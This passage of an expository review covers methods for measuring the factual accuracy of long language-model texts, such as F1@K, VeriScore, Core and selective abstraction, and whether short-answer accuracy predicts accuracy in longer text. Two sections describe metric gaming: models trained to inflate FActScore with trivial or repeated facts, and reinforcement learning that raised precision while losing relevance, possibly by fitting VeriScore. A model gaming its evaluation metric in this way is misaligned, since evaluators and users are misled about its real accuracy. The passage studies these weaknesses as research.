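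Evaluators usually derive K from the models' own responses. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets K to the median number of claims in 16 models' responses, which was 26 for biographies and 32 for a sample of LongFact questions. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, so at least half of the responses get full marks for completeness by definition. Either way, K depends on which models are compared. Adding several models that give long responses raises K and can lower every other model's score, so F1@K results from different papers are often not comparable.

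Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call K "semi-arbitrary" and report precision and the number of supported facts separately. Their other objection, that completeness can exceed 1, doesn't apply to the formula Song and colleagues published, which caps it. Reporting the two numbers separately sometimes makes it unnecessary to choose K. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did worse than DeepSeek V3 on both precision (44.7% versus 55.0%) and the number of supported facts (27.0 versus 30.7). QwQ 32B had lower precision than Qwen 2.5 32B (38.3% versus 51.4%) but stated more supported facts (27.3 versus 21.9), so which of those two is better depends on how much the reader values each measure.

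Using the same K for everyone causes another problem. If reliable sources contain only 15 facts about Furset, a flawless biography containing all 15 scores only 30/79 = 0.38 at K = 64. A test with many little-known people would therefore give low scores even to perfect texts. A biography with 64 supported facts, all about Mary I's childhood, would count as complete, because the rule counts facts without comparing them with a list of what the text should contain.

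Song and colleagues concede that F1@K favours longer responses and that this preference is debatable. In their test, a newer version of GPT-3.5 averaged 8.6 sentences per response and scored 38.1 on biographies, while an older version averaged 16.0 sentences and scored 45.9. They attribute the newer version's lower score to its shorter responses.

### Checking only verifiable claims

The number of facts in a response also depends on what the splitter counts as a fact. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number", as well as opinions and comparisons that no source could confirm. It also split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place" and the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

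VeriScore extracts only claims about a single event or state, including the details of time and place needed to identify it. A model extracts claims from one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before it and one after it as context so that it can replace words like "his" with the person's name. The software then searches Google for each claim, and a model uses up to ten results to decide whether the claim is supported.

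Three people compared claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from the same texts, and they preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. Their instructions were to choose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. The result therefore shows that VeriScore works as designed, but not that its scores are more accurate. VeriScore's restriction to verifiable claims matters less for biographies than for other texts. VeriScore extracted 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies, compared with 0.03 from its fictional stories.

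VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results contradict it or are inconclusive, and most unsupported claims are inconclusive. When people checked 320 claims from several kinds of text against the search results, they found 176 supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era began in 1868. No search result mentioned this. One minus the precision is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a text is false.

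### Trivial and repeated facts

Some verifiable claims are uninformative, such as "Furset is a person". In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much such claims can raise a score. They trained two small models to write biographies that either state the obvious or repeat one easy fact in different words. They then scored the biographies using FActScore with and without a filter called Core.

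| Biographies | Usual FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to be trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to be trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, thus scored much higher than Mistral did with its normal biographies. SAFE was just as easy to exploit. Mistral's SAFE score rose from 61.7% to 84.8% when it wrote trivial biographies.

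Core selects which facts to check. It gives each fact a weight according to how surprising the fact would be to someone who knew only that the subject is a person, exists, is famous and so on:

weight = −log P(fact | obvious facts)

A fact that is certain given the obvious ones has a weight of 0, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. The software then looks for the set of facts with the greatest total weight in which every fact follows from the original sentences and none follows from another. Of the five overlapping facts about the astronaut Michael Collins in FActScore's prompt, Core would normally keep only the most detailed one, so a mistake about his group would no longer count four times.

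The same rule stops a model from getting credit for listing alternatives. If a text claims that a coin lands both heads and tails, ordinary splitting produces one true claim and one false one. Core keeps only the combined claim, which is false, so the score is 0.

Core relies on small models to estimate whether one claim follows from another and how surprising a fact is, and Jiang and colleagues don't expect it to detect every attempt to inflate a score. Core also measures only precision, so if all the facts in the two biographies of Furset are distinct and informative, the short one still scores higher.

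### Training a model on factual precision

Researchers trained Mistral and GPT-2 to write trivial text, but a developer who only wants a more accurate model may get a similar result by accident. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had Llama 3.1 8B write ten responses to each training question and then trained it on the response with the highest precision. Across six sets of questions, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported facts per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

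A longer text is more likely to contain an error. If each fact independently has a 95% chance of being right, a text with 50 facts is free of errors only about 8% of the time. Precision also varies more by chance in short texts, so the most precise of ten responses is likely to be a short one.

The researchers then trained the model further by reinforcement learning. Their reward was

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

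where T is the number of claims in the response and F the number that VeriScore finds supported. W is 1 if a judging model prefers the response to one from the original Llama model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ determine how much detail and relevance count. In the table, the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

| Reward during training | Precision | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Preferred by GPT-4o |
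|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone increased the number of supported facts, so it does not necessarily shorten responses. It did make them less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney and then stated many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made responses even less relevant, although precision and the number of supported facts both rose. F1@K would not have revealed the problem because it is calculated from those two quantities. Chen and colleagues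 imagine an extreme case in which a model recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

When the reward includes relevance, part of the gain appears to be real. On FActScore's 183 biography requests, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% and the number of supported facts rose from 10.3 to 14.8. The training used different questions, so the model probably got better at recalling facts it already stored or at leaving out doubtful ones. But no person checked the responses, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have adapted to the particular way VeriScore scores them.

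### When vague wording is the right choice

A model can also raise its precision by writing "born in Norway" instead of "born in Askvoll". The vaguer statement is true whenever the specific one is, and FActScore counts each as one fact. As with short answers, the score does not reflect the detail the reader loses.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) argues that this loss is often worthwhile. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without the words "very first", the sentence would have been true and informative. The paper's method, Selective Abstraction, makes such changes in five steps.

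1. The model writes a response and splits it into atomic facts.
2. It states how confident it is in each fact.
3. For each fact below a chosen confidence threshold, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions and states its confidence in each.
4. The software keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the fact if there is none.
5. The model combines the remaining statements into a new text.

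To measure what this costs the reader, the researchers estimate how far a statement narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the statement) / log(number of entities of that kind)

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries about 0.39 units of information, "born in England" carries about 0.28, and "is a person" carries none. These values depend on Wikidata's coverage and assume that all listed people are equally likely.

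The researchers varied the threshold and plotted the share of unsupported facts against the share of information that remained. They summarised each curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. On FActScore's biography requests, the area for GPT-5.2 was 11.64 when the software deleted doubtful facts and 7.49 when it made them vaguer, a reduction of 36%. The average reduction for five models was 21% on these requests and 13% on LongFact questions. The gain was only 7% and 8% compared with letting the model rewrite each doubtful fact as it liked, so the ordered series of versions adds less than rewriting itself.

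The method is limited by the accuracy of the model's confidence estimates, because errors the model is confident about stay in the text. Readers may also want the detail that was removed, although both people and a judging model generally preferred the vaguer responses to the originals. "Norway" is the better answer when a model is unsure where Furset was born, but it withholds information if the model could reliably have named Askvoll. Precision is the same in both cases, so evaluators also need to measure how much information remains.

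### Starting from known facts

All of these methods begin with the statements in a biography, and so they can't identify an important fact that the model left out. The alternative is to collect facts about a person first and then compare the biography with each of them. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, used a test of this kind with biographies of 524 computer scientists by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score is

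consistent pairs of biography and fact / all pairs of biography and fact

Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged each pair five times, and the majority decided. Earlier research found that this method agrees with people more than 95% of the time. The judge is given the collected fact, so it relies less on its own memory, but it might still interpret an ambiguous sentence it wrote the same way it did when writing it.

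A biography can be consistent with a fact without stating it. Suppose an evaluator has collected ten facts about a scientist, and the biography states six correctly, contradicts one and omits three. The result depends on how the judge counts the omissions.

| Treatment of omitted facts | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 6/10 = 60% | Completeness |
| Consistent | 9/10 = 90% | Absence of contradictions |
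| Left out of the count | 6/7 = 86% | Accuracy on the facts it mentions |

If omissions count as consistent, a biography containing only the scientist's name gets 100%. If they count as inconsistent, the score measures how much of the collected list the biography covers, which is closer to the meaning of "completeness" than a target number such as K. Either way, the test doesn't detect an invented award that contradicts nothing on the list, so it can't replace checking the biography's own statements.

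Cowen-Breen and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate the score cheaply. Their method builds on a simple correction, in which a cheap judge labels many pairs and an expensive one labels a few of them:

estimate = cheap judge's average on many pairs + average difference (expensive − cheap) on the pairs both judged

If the cheap judge accepts 90% of all pairs, but its acceptance rate is five percentage points higher than the expensive judge's on the pairs both judged, the estimate is 85%. The researchers used 250 expensive labels, and their cheap judges were up to three copies of a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, that debated each pair for one or two rounds. Their method chose how often to use each set of cheap judges, and its estimates had smaller errors than those of the simpler methods they tried with the same budget. The correction improves the overall score but doesn't make the cheap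 judge's verdict on any particular biography more reliable.

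## Whether short answers predict accuracy in longer text

Evaluators often use short questions to judge a model's general accuracy, although Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on SimpleQA carries over to long responses. People who rely on short tests often assume that a model that answers a question correctly once has learned the fact and will state it correctly elsewhere. On this assumption, a model that answers "Askvoll" when asked where Arve Furset was born should also write "Askvoll" in his biography.

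A weaker assumption is that if one model gives more accurate short answers than another, it also writes more accurate long texts. This could be true even if models get many facts wrong in longer text, as long as accuracy drops by about the same amount for every model.

### The same facts asked alone and together

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests the assumption about individual facts with a dataset called SLAQ. The dataset covers 600 English Wikipedia articles from 15 categories, such as algebra, astronomy and theology. Half of the articles have many readers and half have few. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long request for the same five facts. In the paper's example, the long request is to discuss the Punic Wars, covering when the first one took place,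 how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the renowned Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions and requests and found problems in 77. About a third of the answers are entities, and the rest include definitions and properties.

The researchers tested 16 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered the long request and, separately, the five short questions. The models always generated the most likely token, so their answers did not vary randomly. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and its grades matched a person's for 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the facts in the long responses. A fact missing from the long response counted as wrong.

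Most models got 30 to 50% of the facts right in either format, and almost all did better on the short questions. For 73 to 78% of the facts, a model's short and long answers were both right or both wrong. In most of the remaining cases, the model got the fact right only in the short answer.

Agreement of about 75% sounds reassuring, but it includes facts that a model got wrong twice. To find out how often a right answer carries over, we need the share of facts that were right in both formats:

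right in both = (short accuracy + long accuracy − mismatch) / 2

Plausible values for these models are 45% of facts correct when asked alone, 41% correct in the longer response, and 25% correct in only one of the two. A model with these values states 30.5% of the facts correctly in both, which is (45 + 41 − 25)/2. Of the facts it states correctly when asked alone, it also states 68% correctly in the longer response (30.5/45). Of those it gets wrong when asked alone, it gets 19% right in the longer response (10.5/55). A fact is therefore more likely to be correct in the longer text if the short answer was correct, but about a third of the facts with correct short answers are missing or wrong there.

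The researchers also emphasise the share of facts a model gets right in both formats minus the share it gets wrong in both. This measure was negative for every model, from −0.01 to −0.51, which they interpret as systematic failure. However, it always equals short accuracy plus long accuracy minus 1, so a negative value only means that the two accuracies add up to less than 100% and does not measure consistency between the formats.

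They also suggest that agreement of 73 to 78% is an intrinsic property of modern models, but this can't be true of accurate ones. A model that is right on 95% of the facts in both formats can be right in one and wrong in the other on at most 10% of them, so its agreement is at least 90%.

Larger models have done better in a similar test. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took facts about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases from Wikidata. They asked ten models for these facts in more than 20,000 short questions and about 4,000 longer requests that listed what to cover. They counted a fact as known if at least one of a model's five randomly sampled short answers was right. The table shows how many of these known facts five of the models stated correctly in each format when answering without random sampling.

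| Model | Asked alone | In the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.4% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 85.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.7% | 78.9% |

All ten models scored lower in the longer response than on short answers, by 1.0 to 10.8 points. The prompt included an instruction to express any uncertainty, so some of the drop may come from hedged answers rather than wrong ones. Facts that a model got right in a short answer were still right in the longer response more often than in SLAQ, probably because several of these models are much stronger and the facts are simpler.

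### Why later facts are wrong more often

In SLAQ's long responses, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Min and colleagues gave two explanations for a similar decline in biographies. If the model gets later facts wrong because they are more obscure, it would also get them wrong if it had to state them first. If it gets them wrong because earlier errors lead to new ones, it would get more of them right when the preceding text is correct.

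An experiment could separate these explanations in three steps. The experimenter first asks the model for each fact alone, to measure how hard it is. Next, the model states all the facts in one text, in a new random order on each run. If obscurity is the whole cause, each fact's accuracy will be the same wherever it appears in the text. Finally, the experimenter writes two versions of the text's opening, one correct and one with an error, and has the model continue each. Any difference between the continuations is an effect of the error.

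SLAQ includes only the first step. The order of the facts never changes, and ul Islam and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the short answers by position. When o3-mini wrote the questions, it may have started with an article's main facts and then moved on to details. A possible sign of this is that accuracy on the first fact was 51.3%, higher than most models' average on the short questions. The researchers suggest that having to satisfy several requests at once makes recall harder. That may be true, but with a fixed order, we can't separate this effect from that of harder questions at the end. Calculating the accuracy of the existing short answers at each position would help.

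The researchers also found that right and wrong answers came in runs. After four right answers in a row, the next one was right 57% of the time, compared with 30% otherwise. After three wrong answers in a row, the next one was right 24% of the time, compared with 45% otherwise. They conclude that errors lead to more errors and right answers lead to more right answers.

The same pattern can arise when no answer affects another, because a run of right answers also suggests that the topic is well known or the model is strong. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each fact right on half of the topics and a 20% chance on the other half, independently for each fact. Its chances of getting the next fact right are

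after four right answers: (0.7⁵ + 0.2⁵) / (0.7⁴ + 0.2⁴) = 70%

after three wrong answers: (0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.8³ × 0.2) / (0.3³ + 0.8³) = 23%

Its overall accuracy is 45%, so the runs appear to have a strong effect even though they have none.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, carried out the third step with GPT-4o and the 183 biography subjects from the FActScore study. They made a false version of each biography's first sentence. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. GPT-4o then continued from both versions. They checked the results with software that searches Wikipedia and then, if necessary, Google. The software agreed with the majority of three people on 89% of 786 facts, compared with 70% for FActScore's estimator.

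| Part of the biography | Precision with the original opening | Precision with the false opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors hardly affected the rest of the text. However, a wrong birth date gives a model few further details to invent, so the result may not apply to errors that more easily lead to others, such as a wrong birthplace.

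Zhao and colleagues also measured whether errors cluster within a biography. They compared each fact with the average for the same biography, which removes the differences between well-known and obscure people that could explain SLAQ's runs. The correlation between one fact and the next was only about 0.1, and facts further apart were not significantly correlated. Some of this correlation may come from splitting the text into atomic facts, since neighbouring facts can repeat the same mistake.

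The length of the preceding text also had little effect on precision. When GPT-4o wrote 100 to 500 words about a person's early or personal life and then 200 words about their career, the precision of the career section stayed between about 92.3% and 92.8%.

Precision fell when the model had to write more about the same subject, from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. If the first 100 words of the long version are as accurate as the short version, and facts are evenly spread, the other 400 words have a precision of 89.5%, and their error rate of 10.5% is nearly double the 5.5% of the first 100. When GPT-4o wrote about two parts of a life, its precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher at 200 words per part than at 400.

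Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably and then states less certain ones. This supports obscurity over spreading errors as the explanation, at least for GPT-4o. A weaker model makes more errors early and may be more affected by them.

### How wording and context change an answer

A short question is only one way of asking for a fact, so a report of when a model was right is incomplete without the wording of the prompt. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) illustrates this with a training experiment. A model trained on "The capital of X is Y" may complete "The capital of X is" correctly but fail after "The capital of X:". The researchers first trained one model on facts in five such forms and another on the same facts only as statements. Both models then learned new facts. They recalled these almost equally well when prompted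 in statement form, but their results differed sharply for other forms. Whether a model can answer a question therefore depends partly on its earlier practice with that type of request.

The researchers could also enable or prevent recall of a learned fact by changing the model's internal state just before the answer. SLAQ offers weaker evidence of such internal differences. In four small Qwen models, ul Islam and colleagues switched off components one at a time to find which ones each answer depended on. When a model answered correctly in both formats, the two answers shared 31.6% of these components, compared with 27.2% when only one answer was correct.

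Earlier text in a conversation can also keep a model from giving a fact it can otherwise recall. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) asked eight small models 1,500 questions, most of them from PopQA and EntityQuestions. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in both the original wording and a paraphrase, which left between 1.5% and 20.9% of the questions. These low shares reflect missing facts as well as sensitivity to wording. They then contradicted the model's answer in up to four messages until it accepted a particular false answer, and asked the question again.

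In 46 such cases, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly 16 times with the whole conversation in its context, and 42 times when the researchers replaced the conversation with just the original question and a neutral reply. The final question was the same in both conditions. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in this comparison showed no statistically significant difference.

Llama's result shows that a false statement earlier in the text can make a model repeat the error or avoid a fact it could otherwise state. The planted-error experiment is consistent with this, because its later sentences mostly concerned other facts and no user insisted on the error.

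*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that varying the prompt changed results on several factuality tests across many model families. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a chatbot that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Most of these tests use one question at a time, so they show that even short answers vary but don't measure how much accuracy a model loses in a biography.

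### What "the model knows" can mean

A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, so researchers need a rule for counting a fact as known. Yang and colleagues require one right answer in five attempts, Dutta and colleagues require right answers to two wordings, and Calderon and colleagues, in their work on storage and recall, require a model to usually succeed on four different questions. The table shows how often three simplified rules would count a fact as known, assuming attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

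| Rule | 20% chance per attempt | 50% chance per attempt | 90% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right in five | 67% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| Both of two right | 4% | 25% | 81% |
| All four of four right | 0.2% | 6% | 66% |

A fact that a model states correctly half of the time almost always counts as known under the first rule and almost never under the last.

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by how often a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so they don't have to choose a number of successful attempts. The result depends on where the scores come from. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are right, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two right answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" only about 1%, and using these probabilities as scores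 gave a result of 3/8. When the researchers instead asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, the result was 5/8. Scores from their classifier, which uses the model's internal activity, gave 8/8, even though the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

The same choice affects the score across all the questions. The three models averaged 21.2% correct when the software took the most likely token each time. Choosing the answer that the internal classifier ranked highest among the 1,000 attempts raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to any list that lacked it, the classifier ranked a right answer highest for 32.0% of the questions. At least one attempt was right for 44.3% of the questions, although some of those successes were probably lucky guesses. Any of these percentages could be used as a measure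 of how much the models know.

The classifier's 32.0% measures hidden knowledge, which is useful for research but not for readers of the model's text, because they never see an answer that the model ranks highly internally but doesn't write. It is more useful to give them a statement such as "the model answered Askvoll in 18 of 20 attempts, over four wordings" than "the model knows where Furset was born", and to report the result for biographies separately.

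### Comparing whole models

Even if models get some facts right in short answers but not in longer text, short questions could still rank models correctly by their accuracy in longer text. Two sets of published results can be used to test this because they cover the same models on both formats. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models on PreciseWikiQA's short questions and on LongWiki's 250 requests, which need at least a paragraph in reply. The correlations below are calculated from these results and those of Yang and colleagues.

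| Results from | Short score | Long score | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Share of confident answers that are right | Same measure, same facts | 10 | 0.98 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| Bang and colleagues | Accuracy | F1@32 | 13 | 0.76 | 0.36 to 0.92 |
| The same, without GPT-4o | Accuracy | F1@32 | 12 | 0.48 | −0.13 to 0.82 |
| Bang and colleagues | Accuracy among attempted questions | Precision | 13 | 0.60 | 0.08 to 0.87 |

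The intervals treat the models as independent, but several belong to the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The correlation of 0.98 was measured in a favourable setting. Both formats covered the same facts, and the short scores ranged from 47.8% to 86.7%, so weak and strong models were easy to tell apart. The order of the best models was less consistent between formats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4 by 2.5 points on the short questions but trailed it by 1.6 points in the longer responses.

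Bang and colleagues used different facts in the two tests, so their comparison is closer to one between SimpleQA and FActScore. GPT-4o came first in both tests and accounts for much of the 0.76 correlation. Among the other models, Llama 3.3 70B answered 39.8% of the short questions correctly and Qwen2.5 14B answered 18.4%, but they scored 60.0 and 60.1 on the long test. Refusals also weaken the relationship. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the short questions and 23% of the long requests. LongWiki also leaves out the less central half of the Wikipedia pages, where the short questions are hardest.

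Another approach is to modify one model and check whether both scores change. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method that lowered Qwen3 8B's share of wrong claims in long responses from 61.9% to 37.5%, and its share of wrong short answers from 60.6% to 27.6%. Three other methods had smaller effects on both. Both error rates can therefore fall together, although a model can make fewer errors without giving more right answers.

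The effects of training a model to express doubt carried over less evenly between short answers and longer text. Before Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in two ways, it expressed uncertainty about only 2.4% of the facts it didn't know when asked about them alone, and 1.1% in longer responses.

| Training examples | Doubt about unknown facts, asked alone | Doubt about unknown facts, longer response |
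|---|---|---|
| Short answers only | 38.6% | 13.4% |
| Long responses only | 71.3% | 40.7% |

Long examples worked better even for short questions, but they also made the model state fewer of the facts it did know.

Classifiers that detect errors show a similar imbalance. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested classifiers that read the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a wrong item a higher error score than a right one. On long text, classifiers trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long text, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. On short answers, the choice of training text changed the score by less than 0.05. A developer who wants to find errors in biographies therefore needs labelled biographies, even though short answers are much cheaper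 to label.
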